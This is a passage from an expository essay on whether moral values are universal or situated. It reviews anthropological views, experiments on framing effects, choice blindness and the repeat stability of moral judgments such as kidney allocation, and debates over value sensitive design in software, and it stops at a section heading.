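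Kleinman rejects appeals to a universal human nature. He describes the front page of the *New York Times* for 10 March 1998, which carried a headline about mapping the codes that define humans below stories on an atrocity in Kosovo, a presidential scandal and a flood. He says genes explain almost nothing in those other stories. Even if that is true, people everywhere could still share a capacity for shame or grief, and he concedes that there is a finite number of ways of being human. He argues more convincingly that language, memory and relationships turn simple feelings into complicated ones, such as remorse, which may differ from place to place.

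The psychologist and anthropologist Richard Shweder takes a position between these. He proposed that moral concerns everywhere fall into three areas (autonomy, community and divinity) and that cultures balance them differently. Haidt later adapted the scheme. Laidlaw reports that most anthropologists of ethics find it too schematic. But as the anthropologist Heywood explains, they make a universal claim of their own, that people everywhere reason about how they ought to live. This claim does not specify which values people hold.

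Webb Keane's *Ethical Life* (2016) tries to explain how universal capacities could lead to local values. He borrows the idea of an *affordance* from the psychology of perception, where it means a use that an object allows but doesn't require. People can sit on a flat rock, for example, or use it as a table. Keane treats features of human psychology and conversation in the same way. Nearly all children learn to read other people's intentions, share attention and feel for others. People can draw on these abilities to make moral judgments, but each community decides how to use them.

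Keane suggests that people in the Pacific societies that discourage guessing at others' thoughts can read intentions as well as anyone else, but consider it intrusive to talk about them, much as people elsewhere avoid staring. Unlike most claims in this literature, this one could be tested quickly. A researcher could ask Barrett's villagers on Yasawa where the man who took the wrong bag will look for his own.

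## Experiments and repeated questioning of the same person

Psychologists ask the same person the same question twice in the same words, which anthropologists rarely do even when they follow someone for years. The second answer often differs from the first. Suppose an interviewer asks Ines in March whether it is right to read a parent's messages to stop a fraud, and she says yes. Asked again in April, she says no. There are at least four explanations, and each leads to a different prediction about her answer in May.

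*Noise* is a random component in her answers. She may be tired, misread a word or find the case so close that she could go either way. *Sensitivity to context* means a relevant fact has changed, perhaps that her father has learned to recognise scams. *Construction*, as in preference construction, means the interviewer's procedure helps shape her answer. A *real change of mind* means she has found a reason for a new view and will keep it.

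| Explanation | If the interviewer repeats the question exactly | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She flips in both directions | Flips are most common in close cases |
| Sensitivity to context | She repeats herself while the facts stay the same | Her answer shifts in an orderly way when a relevant fact changes |
| Construction | She repeats herself while the procedure stays the same | Her answer shifts when the wording, order or type of question changes |
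| Change of mind | She shifts once and stays there | She can give a reason for the new view |

More than one of these may be true of the same person. Only sensitivity to context directly supports the view that values are situated. If Ines gives two different answers to the same question about the same circumstances, no setting or relationship has changed, so the difference can't show that her values depend on settings.

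Researchers use two main designs. In the first, they give two large random groups different versions of a question. Random variation in people's answers mostly cancels out within each group, so a reliable difference between the groups points to context or construction. In the second, they ask the same person the same question repeatedly, which captures every kind of instability but makes the kinds harder to tell apart.

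### Answers that depend on the procedure

The classic evidence for construction concerns money. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In an invented example, someone might prefer a 90% chance of €10 to a 10% chance of €90, yet price the first at €8 and the second at €12. If she had a settled ranking of the two bets, her choice and her prices should have agreed. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they have to name a price.

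Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, looked for the same pattern in moral judgments about sacrificing some people to save others. In six studies with 719 participants, they found that people's moral ranking of two acts could reverse depending on the task and on whether people evaluated the acts together or separately. An interviewer who asks "Which is worse?" may therefore get a different ranking from one who asks people to score each act.

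People may have values before anyone asks about them, even if their answers vary with the procedure used to ask. A bathroom scale may give a different reading on carpet than on tile, but it still responds to the weight of the person standing on it. Researchers can check this by questioning the same people with several procedures and seeing whether those who care most about honesty under one procedure also do under the others. If they do, the procedure has shifted their answers without creating them.

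### The size of framing effects

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented rather than by its facts. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 example, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of participants favoured the certain option. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% did.

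*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. When each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. But published studies probably exaggerate the effect. There were fewer small studies with weak results than expected, and many results were suspiciously close to the threshold for statistical significance. Adding 93 hypothetical studies to correct for the missing ones reduced *d* to 0.22.

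If half the people approve of an act under one wording, an effect of 0.22 means that roughly 59% would approve under the other, and an effect of 0.50 means that roughly 69% would. The smaller effect is more credible, and it is still large enough to matter to anyone who asks a user a question only once. The evidence is also narrower than the number of experiments suggests, because 207 of the 243 effects in the comparison of scenarios came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

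Some critics deny that the two wordings are equivalent. A speaker who says that a programme will save 200 people may be recommending it, and a listener who notices this is responding to information. If so, some people who seem to be constructing their values as they answer are really responding to context, including the interviewer.

### Lying to a friend and lying to a stranger

An experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron shows a framing effect and a response to context in the same people. Participants read about Nick, who lies to a buyer named Kathy about a likely defect in the car he is selling. They rated his behaviour three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reports that 88% of those who read about the stranger first rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger,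 compared with only 66% of those who read about the friend first.

In both orders, most people thought the relationship affected how wrong the lie was, which is a systematic response to a fact about the case. The gap of 22 percentage points between the two groups is an order effect, and nothing about Nick's conduct can justify it. Perhaps people who had already condemned the lie to a friend felt they had to condemn the lie to a stranger equally.

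Demaree-Cotton calculated such gaps for a range of experiments on order and wording, and treated each gap as the share of people whose judgment depended on the frame. She concluded that, on average, about 80% of people would have given the same judgment under the other frame. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups doesn't reveal how many individuals would change their answer. They are right, so the 80% average is an upper limit. In Nick's case, 22% of people would answer differently in the other order if everyone affected by the order moved in the same direction. But if some moved one way and some the other, the figures of 88% and 66% are compatible with as many as 46% of people changing their answer, 34% in one direction and 12% in the other.

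Experiments that show both frames to the same person avoid this problem, although the person may notice the repetition. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect this way and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that a frame may change how strongly someone holds a verdict without reversing it, which is a problem for any moral profile made of weights.

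Brian Earp and colleagues studied the effect of relationships more systematically in 2021. They found that what people expect of a relationship, such as how much care siblings or housemates owe each other, helps predict how wrong they think an act within it is. Results like these support situated values better than a person's changing answers do, however often the answers change. A defender of fixed values could explain the harsher verdict on lying to a friend by adding loyalty to the list of values, much like family duty in Ines's case. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to test whether the same weight for loyalty also predicts a person's judgments about broken promises, theft and gossip between friends.

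### Choice blindness

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold the moral opinions they report. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Half the participants rated general principles, such as whether society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. The trick worked like this:

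1. A participant rated 12 statements over two pages, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree").
2. As she folded the first page behind the clipboard, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back and came off the page.
3. Underneath were the same statements with their meaning reversed. "Forbidden", for example, had become "permitted".
4. The experimenter asked her to turn back, read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now expressed the opposite of what she had said.

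Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% went on to argue clearly for the opposite of their original view. People were more likely to notice reversals of extreme answers, but they still missed almost a third of those at the very ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better than others at noticing reversals.

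Some participants may have trusted what was on the paper more than their memory, or felt too awkward to object. The researchers tried to prevent this by assuring everyone that they had no agenda, and they counted it as a correction if a participant claimed in the interview afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. A better objection is that people can often see both sides of an issue. Someone who mildly supports surveillance may also know the arguments against it, and can give them if she believes she opposed it a minute ago. In that case, she had a real but weak opinion. Either way, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the speaker held the view before being asked to explain it.

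The effect may also last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that false feedback about people's earlier answers on political issues could produce lasting changes in their attitudes. This complicates the fourth explanation in the table. These participants shifted, kept their new views and could give reasons for them, as people do after a real change of mind, but the shift began with a false belief about what they had said. An interviewer therefore also needs to know how a shift began to recognise a real change of mind.

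### Value priorities over years

Schwartz expects a person's value priorities to last, and two long-running surveys provide evidence on this. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports on a panel of Dutch adults who answered questions about their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. For each value, the researchers calculated the rank-order correlation between waves. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same place in the order from those who cared least about the value to those who cared most, and 0 means that the earlier order does not help predict the later one. The average over nine values was about 0.53 between successive waves, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first wave and the last.

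The twelve-year correlation suggests that noise explains much of why the correlation between waves is only 0.53, which looks low for something that is supposed to be enduring. If people's values had really changed that much between waves, and each change had built on the last, the correlation would have shrunk by about half at every step, to about 0.02 (0.53⁶) after six steps.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much people really changed. Let *q* be the correlation that two surveys would show if nobody's values changed between them, which is below 1 because of noise, and let *s* be the correlation between people's true priorities in one year and the next. The correlation after *t* years should then be

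*q* × *s*ᵗ

Successive waves were two years apart on average, so *q* × *s*² is about 0.53, and *q* × *s*¹² is 0.44. Solving these gives *s* ≈ 0.98 and *q* ≈ 0.55. On this model, people's true priorities are fairly steady and would correlate at about 0.80 over twelve years, but a single survey measures them with a lot of noise. The 0.80 estimate is probably somewhat too high, because a lasting habit of choosing high numbers would look like a lasting value.

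The German panel study in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* suggests that people's value priorities become more stable with age. Participants were about 21 on average when the survey began in 1990. Correlations between successive early waves were mostly around 0.5. By the time participants were in their forties, the correlations had risen to between 0.64 and 0.72 for openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement, the three groups of values with the clearest figures.

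Both surveys compare people with one another. If everyone in the Netherlands came to care more about security by the same amount, the correlation for security would still be perfect, even though security might have overtaken freedom in many people's own rankings. People's values could also change a lot during a single day and still show high stability in this sense.

Ewa Skimina and colleagues studied such swings by *experience sampling*, in which people report what they are doing, thinking and feeling several times a day. Their paper, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, measured "value states", or how important a value is to someone at a given moment. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues had used a similar method in 2014 to record moral and immoral acts in everyday life. These methods capture ordinary situations that questionnaires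 may leave out, and people have less time to forget what happened. But ordinary situations seldom repeat exactly. If Ines cares about security at noon and about kindness at dinner, her values may have changed with the setting, or the same values may have become relevant at different times. Her reports could help distinguish these explanations if they continued long enough to cover many similar situations.

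### The same dilemmas a week apart

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked 288 people, mostly British, to judge exactly the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save several people by causing the death of one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

About half the ratings changed by at least one point. On average, 14% of participants reversed their verdict on a given dilemma by crossing the midpoint of the scale. This ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs to 20% for the one about a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas towards a lone worker. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not just small shifts around the midpoint. Still, 46% of participants didn't reverse any of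 their six verdicts.

The researchers invited people back for a third round to find out whether they had changed their minds for reasons, since a reasoned change should last. They got usable answers from 241 people. Those who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third as people who had not. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

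This is fairly strong evidence that most of the reversals were not settled changes of mind. But participants may still have been reasoning about their answers. A person who sees the force of both sides may lean one way one week and the other way the next, for reasons she could state each time. The design also can't separate noise from temporary influences such as mood, because nobody recorded what participants were feeling or doing when they answered.

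### Ten sessions of choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants read descriptions of 60 pairs of patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers changed the order of the information and sometimes swapped the patients' positions on the screen to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

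They measured *response stability* for each repeated pair:

response stability = times the person gave her more common answer ÷ times she answered the question

Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten presentations has a stability of 80% and an *instability* of 20%. The lowest possible stability is 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half the total. For the same reason, a person who decided all ten answers by coin toss would score about 62% on average, so a stability in the sixties is close to what guessing would produce.

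The percentages also mean something different from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's. If someone answers one way eight times and the other way twice, two of her answers chosen at random will differ 36% of the time. An instability of 14% therefore indicates less steady judgment than a 14% chance of reversing a verdict from one week to the next.

One of the hard cases in the second study looked like this:

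| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

For one controversial pair, participants chose A in 63% of presentations, and their average stability was 86%. Stability was similar for the other two controversial pairs in that study. For the uncontroversial pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, it was at least 99% in both studies. The abstract reports instability of around 10 to 18% on controversial cases. Some people split their answers evenly and others always gave the same answer, but only five of the 52 people in the second study's main analysis were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

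The closer two patients came in a participant's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from all her choices, the more often she departed from her usual choice. This closeness was the best predictor of such flips. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain them, since one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and produced almost no flips. Carelessness doesn't explain much either. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over the flipped answers.

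Many people dropped out. Only 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second answered enough questions for the researchers to include them, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or conscientious. The participants also had nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might be steadier or less steady.

The researchers also measured *model stability*, which is whether a person's way of deciding stayed the same across sessions on different days. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's choices, applied every model to all possible pairs of patients, and counted how often two models predicted the same choice. Models from the same person's sessions agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73 to 75% for models of different people.

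Some disagreement is inevitable when a model has only 60 choices to learn from, so Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. The models of these simulated people agreed about 88 to 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real participants. They interpreted the gap as evidence that real participants had changed how they decided. However, the simulated people made no random errors. Real people who made such errors would also fall below 88%, even if their priorities stayed the same, so the comparison can't separate changes in how people decide from random errors.

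### Four hundred people and three patterns of change

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in which 404 people gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The patients differed on eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Each session again had 60 pairs, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four pairs had more balanced trade-offs.

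Average instability ranged from 6 to 20% across the six pairs and was lower for the two lopsided ones. People who considered more features were also less stable. Their models from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12), but it is better evidence of real drift than the earlier comparison, because constant noise would lower agreement equally after two days and after eight.

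The researchers corrected model stability for chance agreement. Suppose two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 55% by luck. Their stability is then (0.85 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or about 0.67. The researchers next divided participants at the median on each kind of stability and looked at how each of the resulting groups changed:

- **Stable answers (196 people).** These participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. In 147 of them the models were stable too, and in the other 49 they were not.
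- **Unstable answers, stable models (55 people).** They used many features throughout and changed little in how they weighed them. Their flips may have come mainly from close calls.
- **Unstable answers, unstable models (153 people).** They also used many features, but the weights shifted considerably from session to session. They decided faster than the previous group, and their choices were the hardest to predict.

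These groups are less distinct than they look. A median split labels half the participants unstable however steady they all are, and people near the median could easily have landed on the other side. The first pattern also has two possible explanations. People may have worked out what they cared about and dropped the rest, which would be construction leading to a settled view, or they may have become tired and looked for a shortcut. If a participant was learning, the last session is the best guide to her values, but if she was tired, the first one is. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to tell which happened from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

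Asking people for their reasons also has problems, as the park experiment showed. In the kidney study, people who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and their choices was largest among the people with the most stable answers. These people rated more features as important than they seemed to use. They may have misjudged what influenced them, or cared about features that rarely changed their decisions.

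### Whether broad priorities are steadier than verdicts

If people's general priorities were steady and only their verdicts in hard cases wavered, designers could have a program record the priorities once and work out the verdicts from them. The Dutch and German panels make it plausible that priorities are steady, and the dilemmas and kidney studies support the claim that verdicts waver. But these studies used different questions, scales and intervals, so comparing them directly gives only weak evidence that priorities are steadier than verdicts.

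*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) made a closer comparison, measuring the stability of verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas alongside that of answers to two questionnaires of general moral statements, one based on moral foundations and the other on morality as cooperation. All three were about equally stable on three different measures. In the park survey, people were also no better at noticing reversals of their general principles than reversals of their views on current issues. The most stable answers in any of these studies were verdicts on particular cases, the uncontroversial kidney pairs. Stability seems to depend more on how closely balanced a case is than on how general the question is.

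Scores for broad priorities also have an advantage because they usually average several answers, so random errors partly cancel out. Suppose people's answers to any one question about tradition correlate at 0.5 with their answers to the same question a month later. If three such questions measure the same thing and their errors are independent, the average of the three will correlate at 0.75, even though people's commitment to tradition is no steadier. A researcher who averaged each person's verdicts on many similar kidney cases would get a similar improvement.

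The kidney results modestly support the view that people bring fairly fixed priorities to a decision. Boerstler and colleagues found that people were consistent when one patient had a clear advantage and wavered when the two were nearly equal, as we would expect if they had fixed priorities and some randomness in their answers. The similar result in Keswani and colleagues' study is weaker evidence, because random answers shrink the weights that their method estimates, which makes every case look close for an erratic person. Neither study supports a universal list of values, since the priorities concerned features such as waiting time and dependents that the researchers had chosen for one type of decision.

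The results also provide little evidence against situated values, because every patient was a stranger to the participants. A fairer test would repeat the comparison between Ines's father and an elderly neighbour, asking her about each on ten separate days. If she approved nine times for her father and twice for the neighbour, noise of the size in these studies would be very unlikely to produce the gap. If she approved six times for each, her answers would be inconsistent but would show no sign of depending on the relationship.

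## Design projects that looked for values in the field

In the kidney experiments, the researchers decided in advance which features of a patient could matter. Software designers face a similar choice when they want to know what people value. They can take a list of values into the field and ask how each one applies, or they can start without a list and see which values people raise. Much of the debate about these approaches concerns *value sensitive design*, a method that Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have developed since the 1990s.

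### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as what a person or group considers important in life. This includes morning tea and nice manners, although they concentrate on values with moral weight. A project combines three kinds of work:

- In a *conceptual investigation*, designers work out whom a technology will affect and which values are at stake, and they define those values.
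- In an *empirical investigation*, they study the people concerned, with any method from interviews to measurements of heart rate.
- In a *technical investigation*, they examine how an existing technology helps or hinders a value, or build one that supports it better. For example, a video link that blurs the picture protects office workers' privacy but tells their colleagues less about who is in.

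Designers also have to consider *indirect stakeholders*, people whom a system affects although they never use it. In one project, Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues gave office workers a large screen with a live view of the plaza outside. People crossing the plaza appeared on it without knowing, so the team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy. Men in the plaza were also more often concerned about the display of people's images than men who had watched the screen, while women's answers did not differ between the two roles. Men's views of privacy may therefore have depended on whether they were watching or being watched, though the team compared different men in the two roles.

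### Cookies and informed consent

An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Friedman and her colleagues started from a value, informed consent, and proceeded as follows:

1. They defined it, drawing on the ethics of medical and psychological research. Users must receive accurate information about benefits and harms, understand it, be free from coercion, be capable of deciding, and have a clear chance to refuse or withdraw.
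2. They used these five conditions to assess how two leading browsers had handled cookies between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had become more open about cookies, but they still accepted all of them by default and did not explain what harm or good a particular cookie might do.
3. They altered the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Users could click on an entry to learn more or to manage the cookie.
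4. Trials during development led them to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction. People who face constant requests about trivial matters stop paying attention, and then accept or refuse by rote.

The trials changed the team's idea of what consent requires, but they were not designed to find out whether consent was the right value to start from. A poll had found that 88% of users wanted websites to ask for their consent, but some users might have preferred a browser that blocked tracking without asking. The project could easily have recorded these users as disliking distraction when they wanted protection from tracking.

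### The list and its authority

In 2003 Friedman and Kahn published a list of twelve "human values with ethical import": privacy, autonomy, trust, identity, calmness, accountability, informed consent, human welfare, environmental sustainability, freedom from bias, property and usability for everyone. A later version adds courtesy. Friedman and colleagues offer the list as a prompt and say that it is "definitely not" complete, mentioning loyalty, humour and musicality among its many omissions. But the list also defines each value, and a definition can favour one side of a dispute. For example, it defines privacy as a person's right to determine what others may learn about her, and Nissenbaum rejects this idea of privacy as control.

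They also hold that certain values are universal, which they present as a finding of psychology and anthropology. An Inuit family in an igloo, for example, has no separate rooms but follows customs that give its members some privacy. They acknowledge that researchers will find more universals if they define values more abstractly. But at that level of abstraction, knowing that privacy is universal gives a designer very little guidance on what to build. Others dispute the finding. In 2008, David Saab described privacy and autonomy as values of individualist cultures, in contrast to the group cohesion that collectivist cultures prize.

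Value sensitive design has also included the moral claim that these values are valid whether or not a particular group holds them. Friedman and Kahn distinguished obligations, such as not deceiving people, from optional virtues, such as friendliness, and expected designers to respect the obligations everywhere. Anthropology could not establish this moral claim, because people's agreement on a value does not make it right.

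### The case against starting from a list

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche published the best-known critique in 2009. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The list contains values that researchers on human-computer interaction had already studied, and publishing it gives those values a privileged position.
2. A designer who has the list in mind is likely to interpret what people say in its terms and miss what doesn't fit.
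3. Fieldwork could correct this, but the method leaves the choice of empirical techniques open and gives little help in discovering the unexpected.
4. Designers usually define the values before they meet the people, so the definitions shape the questions.
5. The method therefore tends to confirm the values that designers bring to it.

A project in a nursing home illustrates the fourth step. The designers of a system for detecting falls had identified privacy as a value, so they replaced camera images with a virtual model of the resident's room. They overlooked the moral burden on relatives and carers, who could now check on the resident at any hour. They also hadn't allowed for residents who would gladly give up some privacy to be safer.

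The fourth step is also the easiest to dispute. Friedman and colleagues say that a project can begin with a value, a technology or a setting, and that the three investigations should inform one another. In 2012 Alan Borning, one of the method's founders, and Michael Muller pointed out that Le Dantec's own project had begun with a conceptual decision that homeless people were worth studying. They are right that all fieldwork requires some such decision, but choosing which people to study restricts the answers much less than choosing in advance which values to look for.

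### Photographs as a starting point

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche recommended *photo elicitation*, in which participants take pictures of their own lives and discuss them with an interviewer. They illustrated it with three studies, one with homeless people. The main advantage is that participants influence what the interview is about. An interviewer with a list might ask a homeless man whether he worries about privacy, but with a photograph he can raise something else.

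Suppose he brings a picture of his phone. The phone might be how employers reach him, his only link to a daughter who doesn't know where he sleeps, or a way to call for help at night. All of these count as "human welfare", which the list defines as physical, material and psychological well-being. But a designer who wrote down only that label would not know whether to make the phone cheaper, more discreet or harder to steal.

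Jill Woelfer and David Hendry found a real case of this kind while working with value sensitive design. Agencies for homeless young people had a printed flyer listing when and where each service was available, which they gave only to people who came in. An online version would have reached more of those who needed it. But abusive parents, pimps and drug dealers could also have used it to find the young people, who would have had fewer reasons to talk to the staff. Human welfare was at stake on both sides, so naming that value didn't help settle the decision. Woelfer and Hendry worked out these effects by imagining the online flyer in use, and didn't observe what happened after a launch.

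*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes work in which homeless young people marked safe and unsafe areas on a local map and wrote stories about using a phone to stay safe. A team with a list of values can still find such details, but the list may make a hurried team less likely to look for them.

Photographs have their own biases, because a phone is easier to photograph than a debt or an estranged brother, and people may leave out whatever embarrasses them. An interviewer can partly correct for this by asking what is missing from the pictures.

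### Three methods with the same six people

In 2011, Pommeranz and colleagues compared photo elicitation with two alternatives. They asked six people, aged 24 to 53, to spend a week photographing what was important to them, including at least five pictures from work and five from their free time. The participants uploaded the pictures and tagged them with words for values. They then filled in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire and, a day later, talked through the pictures in an interview.

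Most of the values that emerged from one method also emerged from the others, but there were some large gaps:

- On the questionnaire, one woman gave only self-direction and hedonism more than a low rating. Her tags and interview also brought out organisation, efficiency, health and challenge.
- A man who had just started a business rated power fourth among his values, yet nothing in his pictures or his interview suggested it. He did say that he had turned down two contracts because they didn't fit his philosophy.
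- Four people gave universalism a fairly high rating. Only one touched on it in the interview, when he mentioned being tolerant towards his children.

It is hard to say which method was right in these cases. The four may have cared about strangers and nature but had no chance to photograph either that week, or they may have answered the questionnaire to look good. The agreement between the methods is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to translate participants' everyday words into Schwartz's categories before comparing the results. For example, they counted "work-life balance" as self-direction, which loses most of what the participant had said.

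The interviews were much better at connecting a value with a situation. A senior manager had photographed a traffic jam and explained that being alone in the car with music was one of the few restful parts of his day. A questionnaire would probably have missed this. But several participants struggled to name the value behind a picture, and few mentioned trade-offs. The manager's example shows that he valued rest, but not what he would give up for it.

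Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that people need several ways of expressing their values and help in reflecting on them. They designed a phone application that would ask the user to photograph a meaningful moment, tag it, record her feelings, judge whether the situation was good or bad and, if she wished, explain why. She could then reflect further on a linked website and decide what to show the designers, who could ask her questions. Counsellors advised the team to avoid checklists, break reflection into small concrete steps, and respond to a contradiction by politely asking for more detail. The team had built an early version of the application but had not yet tested the complete tool, so there was no evidence that it captured values better than an ordinary interview.

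### Values as hypotheses

All these methods assume that designers should find out what people value and then build accordingly. JafariNaimi and colleagues reject this plan. They argue that a given value may be worth serving in one design and not in another, and that understanding the value better in general won't show which designs should serve it. They want designers to ask what the situation is and what action it requires, and to treat a value as a hypothesis about how to answer those questions. In their view, values are neither unchangeable truths nor mere local preferences.

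The cookie project fits this account quite well. The team assumed that users would be better off if they could consent to each cookie, but learned that too many requests made consent meaningless. The homeless agencies' flyer also fits, because wider access to information is usually good but in this case might have endangered young people.

It is hard to say what would refute such a hypothesis. When people ignored the requests, Friedman's team revised their definition of consent and kept the value. They could equally have concluded that consent was the wrong value for cookies. Observing users does not settle which conclusion to draw, and a team attached to a value can keep revising its definition indefinitely. It would help if designers wrote down beforehand what result would make them abandon the value.

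### Answers that defend the speaker

*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) questions designers' usual assumption that people who answer questions about their values are reporting something in the mind. It uses interviews with designers about how values influenced their work. Many explained where their values came from but had trouble saying how those values affected their decisions. Some product designers talked about a childhood spent in nature or an early move towards vegetarian food. One man who had worked for years in the car industry said he didn't really like cars, and recalled riding his bike as a boy in Yorkshire.

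Such stories make a speaker's values seem reasonable and long-standing rather than a personal bias. The article concludes that people may be managing how they appear to the interviewer, and that their answers need not reveal an underlying mental state. This is a good reason for caution, especially after the park experiment, in which people fluently defended opinions they had never given. But a justification can also be true, and the car designer may have cared about pollution since childhood even if he was trying to present himself well. To find out, a researcher would need evidence from his work, such as his refusal to use a cheaper material.

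Photo elicitation doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who chooses ten pictures for a researcher is also choosing how to appear. Friedman and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, that people often can't reflect directly on their own concepts, so they recommend asking about a specific situation or something the person has just done, and then asking why. In their example, an elderly woman doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why, she says that she might have a new friend and that it is none of their business. Her explanation is as much a justification as the car designer's story, but a designer can learn from it what to leave out of the system.

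### What lists are good for

A designer who accepts only the values she finds locally may have no basis for objecting to harmful ones. If shopkeepers near the youth agencies said they valued a tidy street and wanted to use the online flyer to have homeless teenagers moved on, a designer using a purely local method would record the tidy street as one more value. Le Dantec and his colleagues could reply that the teenagers are local too, but that helps only if someone has asked the teenagers, and it does not explain why their safety should count for more than a tidy street.

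A list does not provide this explanation either. Anders Albrechtslund objected in 2007 that value sensitive design was not committed to any ethical theory and could therefore serve even Nazi values. Noëmi Manders-Huits added in 2011 that it had no way to tell moral values from people's wishes and whims. A designer needs a moral argument to refuse the shopkeepers, and seeing "welfare" on a list can at most remind her to make one.

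Lists are more useful for noticing people who are absent. Patients do not attend meetings about hospital software, and the people in the plaza could not have complained about a camera they didn't know about. In these examples, though, they were considered because someone asked who else would be affected, and a team could ask that without a list of values. Borning and Muller also defend the list, arguing that many projects have no time for fieldwork and that a prompt makes designers less likely to overlook something.

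They also proposed that value sensitive design take no position on whether values are universal, and leave researchers to state and defend their own. They worried that people who believe in universal values sometimes come to see their own group as the keeper of those values. They wanted anyone who publishes a list of values to say who wrote it, which in this case was Western, upper-middle-class academics, and they wanted reports to quote participants more and make clear who the researchers are. These changes are sensible, but each team must still decide for itself what to do about the shopkeepers.

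The UrbanSim project, which Borning worked on, suggests a practical answer. UrbanSim is a program that predicts how a city will develop under different policies. Its designers committed to only three values: fairness, accountability and support for democracy. They left residents and officials to judge the predictions by whatever else mattered to them, from walkable streets to property rights. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, so they scheduled regular reviews to make sure that economic development got equal treatment. The three fixed values governed the procedure, and would have given the designers grounds to reject a request to rig the model without requiring them to decide what a good city is.

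### How the method changed

The 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues answers some of the criticism. Its summary of the method does not mention universal values and says that culture and context affect how people understand benefit and harm. The survey compares values to the threads of a spider's web, in which touching one moves the others, and notes that their balance can change over time. Designers have to distinguish the values a project officially supports from their own and from those of the people affected. The survey also describes fourteen methods, including long-term fieldwork, which largely answers the complaint that designers had too little guidance. More recently, the method's website, *About VSD*, has described a set of tokens that help designers identify people a project has excluded.

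One of the fourteen methods, *value dams and flows*, protects minorities without a list of values. Designers first drop any option to which even a small percentage of people strongly object, then favour the remaining options that many people like. Suppose that 4% of employees strongly object to a shared calendar that shows the titles of their appointments. The designers would remove the titles, even if most employees found them handy. They would not need to know whether the 4% were protecting their privacy, their health records or a job search. This makes the method practical for designing a calendar, but designers learn little from it about any one employee's outlook.

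### What a case report can establish

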